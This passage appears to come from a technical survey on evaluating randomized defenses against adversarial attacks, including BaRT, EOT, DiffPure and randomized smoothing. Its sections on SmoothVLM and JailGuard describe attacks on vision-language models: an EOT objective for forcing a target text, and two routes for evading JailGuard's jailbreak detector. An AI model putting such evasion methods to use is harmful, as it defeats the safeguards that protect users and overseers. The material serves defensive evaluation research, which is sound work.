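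The designers' own figures show one of the five warning signs, a black-box attack that beats the white-box attacks. The strongest attack, which left 78.1% accuracy, used examples transferred from an independently trained network, while the best white-box attack using BPDA left 80.2%. The margin is small, but a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one. Tramèr and colleagues also found that transferred examples rarely succeed even half the time, so 78.1% is probably a loose upper bound on the defense's accuracy under attack. The jagged loss that Xiao and Zheng rely on resembles that of k-winners-take-all, which they also helped to design, and that defense failed once attackers averaged over a wide enough neighborhood. It is an open question whether the same attack, or one that an outside team built for this defense, would break it.

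Combining several transformations has not solved this problem so far. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested an ensemble defense built on different image transformations and found it less robust to adaptive attacks than expected from its design.

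## Random input transformations: Barrage of Random Transforms, SmoothVLM and JailGuard

In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which randomizes images much more heavily than the resizing defense that Athalye and colleagues had broken the year before. BaRT applies a random selection of alterations to each image, in random order and at random strengths. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) sorts these alterations into ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and denoising. A network classifies several altered copies of the image, and a majority vote decides the label.

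Raff and colleagues reported that Barrage of Random Transforms achieved 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet. Their tests included an adaptive attack that combined BPDA with EOT, but no black-box attacks.

### Why the first gradients were poor

Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and computed gradients through the imitations. They did this even for most of the transformations that have exact gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) tested whether that choice mattered. Raff and colleagues could not release their code, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and attacked it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, using 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a budget of 16/255.

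| Source of the attack's gradient | Accuracy, nearly complete BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks, as in the original evaluation | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where available, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact gradients throughout | Not possible | 26.1% |

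In the right-hand column, with the same defense and number of steps, replacing the imitations with exact gradients lowers the defense's score by 39 points. The imitations do worse even than the identity, which ignores the transformations.

Sitawarin and colleagues give several likely reasons. Each output pixel of the imitation networks can depend only on input pixels up to about 11 positions away, but cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image moves content much further. The networks were also trained on clean images, while the attack gave them images already altered by other transformations. And because BaRT chains its transformations, their gradients are multiplied together, so one bad gradient can make the whole product inaccurate.

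The imitations' mean squared error, the usual measure, looked acceptable at below 0.01 per pixel. But that bound allows a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than the attack's perturbation budget. Similar outputs also don't guarantee similar gradients, which the attack needs.

The 25.2% was measured on a rebuilt BaRT with ten classes and without a few of the original transformations, so it does not replace Raff and colleagues' ImageNet figure. It is still good evidence that their attack was too weak to support that figure.

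### A stronger attack on random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defense of this type that they could. They used only differentiable transformations, tuned the settings by automated search and averaged the network's predictions over 20 random draws. The defense classified 89.0% of clean Imagenette images correctly. PGD with ordinary EOT reduced this to 70.8%, and their own attack reduced it to 6.3%.

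The new attack changes what it averages. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues average the network's raw class scores over the draws first, and then maximize the lead of the best wrong class over the correct class $y$:

$$L = \max_{j\neq y} F_j - F_y, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[f(t(x))]$$

The attack also gives less weight to gradients that pass through the network's residual blocks than to those that take the shortcuts around them, because the shortcut gradients are more consistent between draws. Finally, it accumulates momentum over its steps, so that one noisy gradient cannot reverse its direction. Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes together reduced it to 51%, so the attack needs all three to reach 6.3%.

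The defense shuffles the order of its transformations for every draw. Keeping one order for all the draws within a step is a simple change that also strengthened the attack, lowering accuracy under ordinary EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%. The resulting gradient is biased, since it reflects only one order at a time, but less noisy.

On CIFAR-10, the defense's accuracy was much closer under the old and new attacks, at 33.8% and 29.9%. Adversarial training without randomness did better than the random defense on both datasets, with 37.1% on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10. Training the random defense on adversarial examples raised its accuracy to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the Imagenette failure to training on examples from a 50-step attack, while their full attack takes more than a thousand steps to level off.

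### How many draws a gradient needs

If the gradient at one pixel has standard deviation σ across draws, the average of $n$ independent draws has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many draws. Suppose the true gradient at a pixel is one tenth of σ and the noise is normally distributed. A single draw then has the right sign 54% of the time, compared with 62% for an average of ten draws and 84% for an average of a hundred.

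Extra steps can partly replace extra draws. For smooth convex problems, the error of gradient descent with noisy gradients after $T$ steps is of order $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Averaging $n$ draws per step changes the second term to $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$, which depends only on the total number of gradients computed. Attacks on neural networks are not convex problems, so this is only a rough guide.

Increasing the number of draws helps little when the loss is poorly chosen. With 200 steps, Sitawarin and colleagues' ordinary EOT attack left accuracy at 74.8%, 74.5% and 76.1% with 5, 10 and 20 draws. A tester who saw only these results might reasonably conclude that the attack had converged and that the defense was about 75% robust. With the loss on averaged scores, the same numbers of draws left accuracy at 70.7%, 66.6% and 62.5%, and it was still falling. Accuracy that levels off shows that one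 attack has stopped improving, which is a reason to try a different loss before reporting the result.

The number of draws needed also depends on how much the draws disagree. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that PGD without averaging could defeat an ensemble that picks a member network at random, as long as the members shared an architecture, because the same adversarial examples fooled all of them. Ensembles of more varied networks resisted PGD without averaging, but AutoAttack still worked on them. Against Sitawarin and colleagues' defense, where the draws disagree much more, AutoAttack with ten EOT draws left accuracy at 85.5%.

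### One draw, any of ten, or a majority

A randomized defense can classify the same image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so each adversarial image has a success probability $p$ per draw. Testers can use $p$ to score an attack in several ways. If the attacker may submit the image ten times, with fresh random numbers each time, the attack succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$. If the system draws ten times and takes the majority result, the attacker needs at least six successes.

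| Success chance per draw | At least once in ten submissions | Majority of ten draws | All ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 0.0003% | About 0% |
| 30% | 97% | 4.7% | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 35% |

An image that succeeds 5% of the time has a 0.40 probability of defeating a system that permits ten attempts. If the system instead takes a majority vote over ten random draws, the image succeeds about three times in a million, so an attacker would need about 360,000 submissions on average. The measure of attack success should match the deployed system, including how often a user can resubmit. The count used in 2018, which required an attack to work ten times out of ten, favors the defense most.

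Voting makes the more common outcome across random draws even more likely. In the table, it slightly raises the success rate of an image that has a 60% chance of success on each draw. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), which added random noise inside a network, reported the same effect. Combining 50 noisy runs raised accuracy by about 8 points against weak attacks but lowered it against strong ones.

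An average attack success rate over many images doesn't show how success varies between images. Suppose a report gives a rate of 5% per random draw. If every image has a 5% chance on each draw, at least one of ten submissions succeeds for 40% of images, and voting across draws stops nearly every attack. If one image in twenty always works and the rest never do, the attack succeeds on 5% of images with either ten submissions or voting, so voting adds no protection. A tester can tell these cases apart by running the defense many times on each image and reporting the spread of per-image success rates.

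Attacks should also optimize the metric used in the evaluation. AutoAttack usually stops working on an image once the model misclassifies it, but a random defense may have misclassified it by chance. The 85.5% accuracy under AutoAttack comes from fresh runs on the finished images, and it drops to 77.3% if any misclassification during the attack counts. Sitawarin and colleagues report average accuracy over ten fresh runs, and note that the best attack for succeeding at least once in several attempts would be very different from EOT.

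### SmoothVLM: a vote over masked copies

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, used voting to protect VLMs from adversarial patches. A patch attack changes only one small region of the image, but it can change the pixels there by any amount, as a sticker on a real object would. The attacker wants the model to produce a particular text or its equivalent.

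SmoothVLM makes $N$ copies of the image and sets a random share of the pixels in each to zero. The VLM answers every copy, a second language model judges whether each answer achieves the attacker's goal, and the system returns one of the answers on the majority side. Sun and colleagues tested it on 300 images that had defeated the undefended model, and with ten copies fewer than 5% still succeeded. However, the judge is defined as comparing each answer with the attacker's target text, which is available in testing but not in deployment. A deployed system would need a different judge, whose mistakes would affect the vote.

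Sun and colleagues also derive a probability that the defense succeeds. Suppose that one masked copy defeats the attack with probability α. The defense succeeds if the attack still works on at most half of the copies, and adding up the chances for each such number $j$ gives

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}$$

To bound α, they assume that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once the mask covers a share $q$ of the patch. Here ε is an error probability, not the perturbation budget. They subtract μ from this lower bound to allow for the mask also covering parts of the image outside the patch, then multiply the result by the probability that the mask covers enough of the patch.

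Suppose a patch has 2,500 pixels, the attack fails once 10% of them are masked, and ε and μ together are 0.05. If the defense masks 10% of the image, it covers enough of the patch only about half the time, so α is about 0.48 and the guaranteed success rate of a vote over ten copies is below 60%. If the defense masks 12%, it almost always covers enough, α is about 0.95, and the vote fails about three times in a million. The formula counts a five-to-five tie as a success for the defense. Sun and colleagues' pseudocode gives ties to the attacker, which raises the failure rate to about 64 in a million.

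The guarantee depends on ε, which Sun and colleagues estimate from patches their own attacks produced. An adaptive attacker would look for a patch that keeps working under the mask, and ε could be close to 1 for such a patch.

### An EOT objective for text output

Although text output blocks the gradient, an attacker who fixes a target text in advance can compute the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and these probabilities do have gradients. For a target with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$, an image $x$ and a patch $P$ placed on it, the EOT objective is

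$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p\big(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,t(x\oplus P)\big)\Big]$$

At each step the tester draws several random masks $t$, averages the gradient of the bracketed sum over them, and updates only the patch's pixels. A low average loss does not guarantee that most copies produce the target, so the final score still has to include the vote and the judge.

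Sun and colleagues wrote a similar objective, but their mask covers only the patch, whereas SmoothVLM masks the whole image. Their optimization ran for 8,000 steps, about 50 minutes on one GPU, and could not reach the loss they consider necessary for an attack. The attacks almost never succeeded. They argue that text is a harder target than a class label because the attacker has to control a long sequence of outputs. This is plausible, since a model that gives each of 20 target tokens a probability of 0.95 produces the exact sequence only 36% of the time.

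Their loss, however, measured the distance between the patched image's internal representation and that of a target image, across 576 tokens. Matching a whole representation is a stricter requirement than getting a certain answer. They considered combining EOT with the loss on the target text intractable, because an attack with that loss already took half an hour and EOT would make it at least ten times slower. A serious attacker could still spend five hours on one GPU. The failed optimization therefore shows that this attack was too weak, but a patch that survives masking may exist.

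Their evaluation also omits perturbations spread over the whole image, to which Sun and colleagues say SmoothVLM remains vulnerable. It also omits semantic attacks, which work through the meaning of legible content. A printed sentence usually stays readable when a tenth of its pixels are masked, so there is no reason to expect the instability that SmoothVLM relies on.

### JailGuard: looking for disagreement

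Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, use random changes to detect attacks. Their starting point is that an attack input tends to be fragile, so small changes to it should alter the model's answers much more than small changes to an ordinary input would. For images, JailGuard makes eight variants, each by rotation, blurring or a reduction in the number of color levels, and sends all eight to the model. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the similarity $S_{i,j}$ of every pair of answers. It then rescales each row of similarities to add up to 1, which gives a distribution $Q_i$ for each answer, and compares the distributions by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

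$$D_{i,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

JailGuard flags the input if any $D_{i,j}$ reaches 0.025, or if all the answers contain refusal phrases.

Suppose seven answers are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them. The largest divergence is then about 0.065, and JailGuard flags the input. If the similarity is 0.8 instead, the largest divergence is about 0.012, and the input passes.

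On 400 attack images and 600 ordinary ones, JailGuard detected 88% of the attacks, compared with 34% for the better of two earlier methods. Its precision was 74%, so it also flagged about 124 ordinary images, or one in five. The evaluation used the whole dataset, including the 70% on which the designers had tuned the threshold and the choice of transformations, so performance on new inputs is probably somewhat lower.

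The adaptive test covered 200 text prompts and no images. One of JailGuard's methods for text concentrates its changes on sentences with frequently repeated words, so the designers added harmless sentences full of such words to draw the changes away from the attack. Detection fell from 90% to 84% in the worst case. The test targets one way of choosing where to make changes, but not the comparison of answers on which the detector depends.

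An attacker could defeat that comparison with an image that makes the model give the same target answer to every variant. All the similarities are then 1 and every divergence is zero, so JailGuard lets the image through. Minimizing the EOT objective over JailGuard's own transformations therefore also optimizes against the detector. The attacker can backpropagate through rotation and blurring, and use identity BPDA for the reduction in color levels.

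An attack image could also evade JailGuard by being extremely fragile. If every change removes the image's effect and the model answers all eight variants normally, the answers agree and contain no refusals, so JailGuard passes the original image to the model. JailGuard's rule for refusals does not cover this case. Both routes follow from the detection rule, but a tester would have to measure how often an attack can use them.

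*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) independently re-implemented JailGuard on top of existing VLMs, using the original default thresholds. JailGuard's designers recommend retuning its settings for each model, so a comparison using the defaults could understate its performance. The re-implementation shows that others can run the detector, but measuring its robustness to an adaptive attacker requires a test that targets the agreement between answers.

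### Ensemble Everything Everywhere: an optimizer that got stuck

A later defense shows why a stalled optimization, like the one against SmoothVLM, is weak evidence of robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, shrink an image to several resolutions, add random noise and feed all the versions to one network. Additional classifiers make predictions from the network's internal layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across layers from all of that class's scores, and finally takes the third-highest resulting score for each class.

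The defense appeared robust to AutoAttack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also started from a uniform gray image, optimized it toward a chosen class and got recognizable pictures of that class. This suggested that the gradients were informative and that the network relied on the same features that people use.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ran two checks before building a new attack. They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they held the random numbers constant. They also retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and ran the original attack on this altered network. The attack found these examples only 60% of the time, so its failure against a defense would not show that the defense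 had no adversarial examples.

| Attack, each row adding to the one before from PGD onward | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Optimize with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then test on the real defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
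| More draws, adjusted steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax caused the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. CrossMax's output for a class depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and which ones it uses changes from image to image, so the gradient gives little information about the rest. The attack replaces CrossMax on both the forward and backward passes, an approach that had failed against PixelDefend. It works here because both versions share the same network and features, so images that fool one often fool the other. In a test on 32 images, increasing the number of draws per step kept lowering accuracy up to about 100 draws, with no consistent gain for the attacker beyond that.

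The reported accuracies come from 100 images per dataset, so sampling error alone could shift a figure of 11% by about 6 points in either direction. This is small compared with the 50-point drop.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded its perturbation budget. The code ran up to 20 rounds and measured each round's perturbation from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so a limit of 8/255 could grow to 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the table above gives their corrected figures. They now save the finished images and use a separate script to check them against the original data and the real defense, a practice any tester could copy.

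Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly bounded adaptive attacks, for a stronger version of the model that uses all 54 layers of the network. The corrected attack reduces accuracy to 13.6% on the version produced by the public code. Both figures may be right because the models differ, and both are far below the 48% measured with AutoAttack.

Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks change what people perceive, which would make them poor examples of model failure. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model. Two images and a short list are too little evidence to show how often this happens. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found some perturbations that people could interpret and others they could not. They also note that ME-Net had interpretable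 gradients but turned out to have little robustness.

### What randomness and voting can buy

Defenders can fairly reply that a defense can be useful without being completely robust. Dean and Sarkar (2022) argue this in *A Perturbation Resistant Transformation and Classification System for Deep Neural Networks*. Their system pushes one copy of an image toward each possible class and takes a vote among the copies. It changes the network's original answer only if enough copies agree on a new one. An attacker who knows the system must find a single perturbation that makes copies pushed in different directions agree on the same wrong label. Dean and Sarkar report that the system made adversarially trained networks more robust even against end-to-end attacks, and they recommend it mainly for such networks.

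Sun and colleagues report that making one adversarial patch took about 30 minutes on a GPU, while SmoothVLM needed less than a minute to check an image using ten copies. But the defender has to spend that time on every image, including harmless ones, while the attacker makes a patch once and may use it successfully many times. Randomness hinders the attacker most clearly when the system also limits the number of attempts. The image with a 5% chance of success per draw has a 40% chance over ten submissions, but only 5% if the system blocks the account after one.

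Randomized smoothing offers a stronger kind of assurance. It trains a classifier on noisy images, classifies many noisy copies of each input and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share $p$ greater than one half of all possible noisy copies get the same label, then no perturbation with Euclidean length below

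$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This certificate holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented.

The defender cannot run every possible noisy copy, so it must estimate $p$ from a sample, and a small sample gives only a weak guarantee. The table shows the best case, in which every sampled copy gets the same label, at σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence.

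| Noisy copies | Share $p$ that the sample proves | Certified radius $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 0.708 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Sun and colleagues describe SmoothVLM as 10,000 times more efficient than randomized smoothing because it uses 10 to 20 copies instead of 100,000. SmoothVLM can use so few because it assumes values for ε and μ, whereas randomized smoothing measures $p$ for each input. SmoothVLM's formula therefore holds only for attacks that satisfy those assumptions.

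Real certificates cover only small perturbations. Changing every color value of a 224-pixel square image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 12.2, more than twelve times the largest radius in the table. The certificates also require a classifier that stays accurate on noisy images and chooses among fixed labels. A VLM can produce any text, so a defender would first need a judge that reduces each answer to a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The certificate would then apply to the judge's label, even if that label is wrong.

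## DiffPure: diffusion purification in front of an image classifier

Diffusion purification adds random noise to each input, as randomized smoothing does, but removes it before classification, so a defender can put the purifier in front of an existing classifier without retraining it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra training data. Attacks with better gradients have since reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 47% when the defender purifies each attacked image once, and much lower when the attacker can try repeatedly.

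### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns from clean images how to undo noise a little at a time. Its time variable $t$ runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise. DiffPure goes only as far as a time $t^*$ and then comes back. For an attacked image $x_a$, adding the noise takes a single calculation:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, not the perturbation budget, and $\alpha(t^*)$ falls from 1 toward 0 as $t^*$ grows. The CIFAR-10 result above used $t^* = 0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and each pixel receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1.

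A neural network then removes the noise in 100 small steps, each of length $dt = -0.001$:

$$\hat{x}(t+dt) = \hat{x}(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[\hat{x}(t) + 2\,s_\theta(\hat{x}(t),t)\big]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, the direction that most quickly increases a noisy image's probability. $\beta(t)$ is the noise level set by the schedule, and $d\bar{w}$ is a small amount of fresh random noise. After the last step, the classifier labels the result $\hat{x}(0)$. Because both stages are random, the same input gives a different purified image every time.

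The diffusion time $t^*$ must be large enough for the added noise to remove the perturbation, but small enough to preserve the content that the classifier needs. When Nie and colleagues raised $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1, clean accuracy fell from 91.03% to 89.02%, while accuracy under an attack combining BPDA with EOT rose from 77.43% to 81.40%.

### Why the designers expected natural images back

Nie and colleagues proved that noise brings clean and attacked images closer together. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the distributions of clean and attacked images after noising to time $t$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them can only fall as $t$ grows. Xiao, Chen and colleagues, also in 2022, derived what a perfect denoising network would return:

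$$\Pr(\hat{x}(0)\mid x) \;\propto\; p(\hat{x}(0))\cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\|\hat{x}(0)-x\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha(t^*))}\right)$$

An output is likely if it is both a probable natural image (the factor $p$) and close to the input (the exponential). Adversarial images have very low probability under $p$, so the purifier should almost never return one.

Neither result guarantees robustness. The first shows that the divergence falls but not how far it has fallen by $t^*$. A perturbation of 8/255 is 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the attacker can coordinate the changes to all of them, whereas the noise is random. Measured along the direction of a full-size perturbation, the clean and attacked images are still about ten standard deviations apart after noising. The noisy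 image therefore still contains the perturbation, and the denoising network has to remove it.

Nie and colleagues also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$, so it is lowest when $t^*$ is zero and there is no purification. It limits the damage purification can do to an image, but it doesn't show that purification removes the perturbation.

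Xiao and colleagues' formula assumes a perfect score network, and even then the output depends on the input $x$. An attacker can therefore try to find an $x$ that makes the output more likely to be a natural image that the classifier gets wrong.

### Gradients that exist but cost too much

Every denoising step is differentiable, so DiffPure has an exact gradient, unlike a defense that rounds pixels. That gradient is hard to compute because ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values at every step, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) also describe a chain of thousands of layers, deep enough for gradients to vanish or explode. They found that an earlier attack using ordinary backpropagation, which its designers had run with only 14 steps on CIFAR-10, could not scale to 30.

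Most designers of earlier purifiers used black-box attacks or identity BPDA to avoid the problem. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which treats the gradient as a quantity that changes over time according to its own differential equation. Solving this equation backward from the output gives the gradient at the input. The solver reconstructs the intermediate images along the way instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant however many steps there are. The gradient is exact in theory, but a solver that takes finite steps makes small errors, so the reconstructed images can drift from those the purifier produced.

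Nie and colleagues used this gradient in AutoAttack, averaged it over 20 random draws per step, and measured accuracy on 512 test images. This was a much more serious evaluation than earlier purifiers had received. When they made the denoising steps deterministic, accuracy under the same attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. This could have raised doubts about the evaluation, but they concluded that randomness makes the defense more robust. Another explanation is that randomness made the attack's gradient worse. Later teams measured accuracy of about 47% for the random version, which suggests that the worse gradient accounts for much of the gap.

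### Why the identity is a poor stand-in here

Identity BPDA suits JPEG compression because small changes to many pixels change the compressed image by about the same amount on average. It also suits a mild blur, which spreads a change over neighboring pixels but keeps most of its direction. It is less well suited to a diffusion purifier. The purifier's output also resembles its input, but an attacker needs to know how the output responds to small changes, and the purifier is designed to cancel many of them.

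Suppose images have two pixels, and in every natural image the two values add up to 1. A purifier moves any input to the nearest natural image, so it turns (0.70, 0.32) into (0.69, 0.31). Suppose also that the loss at the classifier's input rises at a rate of 3 with the first pixel and 1 with the second. An attacker who approximates the purifier's gradient with the identity gets (3, 1) and raises both pixels by 0.01, to (0.71, 0.33). The purifier still returns (0.69, 0.31), so the loss does not change. The exact gradient is (1, −1), because the purifier's output depends only on the difference between the pixels. Raising the first pixel and lowering the second by 0.01 gives (0.71, 0.31), which the purifier turns into (0.70, 0.30), and the loss rises by 0.02.

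Identity BPDA also overstates the robustness of real purifiers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared it with attacks that differentiate through the purifier or a shortened version of it. DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA and 46.84% under the attacks with better gradients. Accuracy fell further, from 75.59% to 24.06%, for GDMP, a 2022 purifier that pulls each denoising step toward the original input to preserve the image's content.

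### A shorter purifier for the attacker

Lee and Kim computed their gradient through what they call a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. With 10 steps instead of 100, for example, ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker optimizes the image against this shorter purifier, and the tester evaluates it on the full one. This works because the two purifiers behave much alike.

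With PGD and EOT, this gradient reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used the adjoint method. Lee and Kim found a similar flaw in SODEF, a non-diffusion defense whose designers had also relied on the adjoint method. Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, SODEF's accuracy was 57.76%, higher than the underlying classifier's 53.69%. With direct backpropagation, it fell to 49.28%, so the defense had made the classifier less robust.

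Measured robustness depended on the attack algorithm as well as the gradient. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT, possibly again because AutoAttack stops at the first misclassification. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT and direct backpropagation through the whole defense, or the surrogate process if there isn't enough memory.

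Kang and colleagues attacked the same problem in a different way. Their attack, DiffAttack, keeps optimizing images that the system has already misclassified, and adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\,d(x_t, x'_t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at time $t$ while the purifier is adding noise, $x'_t$ is the image at the same time while it is removing noise, $d$ is the distance between them, and $w(t)$ weights the different times. Maximizing the distance disrupts the reconstruction. Because the attack measures the distance at many intermediate times, part of the gradient passes through far fewer steps. Kang and colleagues also used gradient checkpointing (explained below) to compute gradients with almost constant memory for up to 1,000 diffusion steps.

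DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points on each of three classifiers, to between 28% and 33%. Kang and colleagues changed both the loss and the gradient computation, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. Lee and Kim reached the same accuracy with an ordinary loss, which suggests that the gradient computation accounts for most of the drop.

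### Gradient checkpointing and how it can go wrong

Checkpointing saves memory by repeating computation. The forward run saves only the image before each denoising step and discards everything the network computed inside the step. For CIFAR-10, that comes to about 100 images of 3,072 numbers. The backward run begins at the last step. It loads the image saved before that step, repeats the step while keeping the network's internal values, uses them to carry the gradient back across that one step, frees the memory and moves to the step before. For a loss $F$, each move computes

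$$\nabla_{\hat{x}(t)}F = \nabla_{\hat{x}(t)}\big\langle \hat{x}(t+dt),\ \nabla_{\hat{x}(t+dt)}F\big\rangle$$

where the second factor in the brackets is the gradient from the previous move, held constant. The whole calculation costs about one extra run of the purifier. Its result is exact, but only if each repeated step reproduces the original one exactly.

In *DiffBreak* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue that earlier attacks violated this condition or made related mistakes. Their toolkit includes a gradient module, DiffGrad, meant to fix these problems.

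| Fault | What goes wrong | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few random draws | The averaged gradient is noisy | Variation fell sharply up to about 64 draws; earlier attacks used 10 to 20 |
| Inconsistent time values | The solver and the repeated steps round time differently, so the network runs at slightly different times | At $t^* = 0.1$, the error is as large as the correct gradient |
| Randomness not replayed | A repeated step uses different noise, or the GPU library picks a different convolution routine | 0.007% for the routine; new noise matters only for some guided purifiers |
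| Missing guidance gradient | In GDMP, the input also affects the output through the guidance, and this path needs second derivatives, which software disables by default | Error over 10,000 times the correct gradient at $t^* = 0.036$ |
| Misapplied surrogate process | The code computes images with small steps but gradients with larger ones | Error about as large as the correct gradient |

Kassis and colleagues measured these errors on one CIFAR-10 image, so the sizes are only illustrative. They found the last fault by reading the public code of DiffHammer, an attack from 2024. Their evidence for the time-rounding fault in other teams' attacks is weaker, because they inferred it from a software library that those teams "likely" used. To test their own module, they check that every repeated step exactly matches the image saved during the forward run. Anyone who writes such an attack can use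 this simple test.

The table below shows the accuracy different teams measured for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, using the same classifier architecture, a budget of 8/255 and one purification of each finished image.

| Year | Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Identity BPDA | PGD with EOT | 81.40% |
| 2022 | Adjoint method | AutoAttack with EOT | 70.64% |
| 2023 | Surrogate process | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |
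| 2023 | Checkpointing | DiffAttack | 46.88% |
| 2025 | Checkpointing | AutoAttack | 62.11% |
| 2025 | Checkpointing with DiffGrad | AutoAttack, 10 steps | 48.05% |

Kassis and colleagues emphasize the last two rows. The 62.11% comes from Liu and colleagues, who also meant to use exact gradients, so the 14-point drop suggests that their implementation was faulty. But two attacks from 2023 had already lowered accuracy to the same level as DiffGrad, within the uncertainty of samples this size. DiffGrad therefore corrected a recent overestimate but found no new weakness under this way of counting. DiffAttack would probably have been less effective if the time-rounding fault had affected every earlier use of checkpointing.

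Kassis and colleagues stress that they used only 10 steps, where earlier attacks took up to 100. But they averaged gradients over 128 draws at each step, for a total of 1,280 gradients per image. An attack with 100 steps and 10 to 20 draws per step would need 1,000 to 2,000, so the reduction in gradients is much smaller than the reduction in steps.

DiffGrad made more of a difference for GDMP. GDMP's reported accuracy was 90.06% under an attack that ignored the purifier. The surrogate process reduced this to about 24%, and DiffGrad, which includes the guidance gradient, to 19.53%.

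### Counting repeated attempts

The scores above are based on a single purification of each finished image. When Wang, Fu and colleagues introduced DiffHammer in 2024, they instead purified each attacked image ten times and counted the attack as successful if any of the ten led to a wrong label. They were modeling a service such as a login page, which blocks a user after a limited number of attempts.

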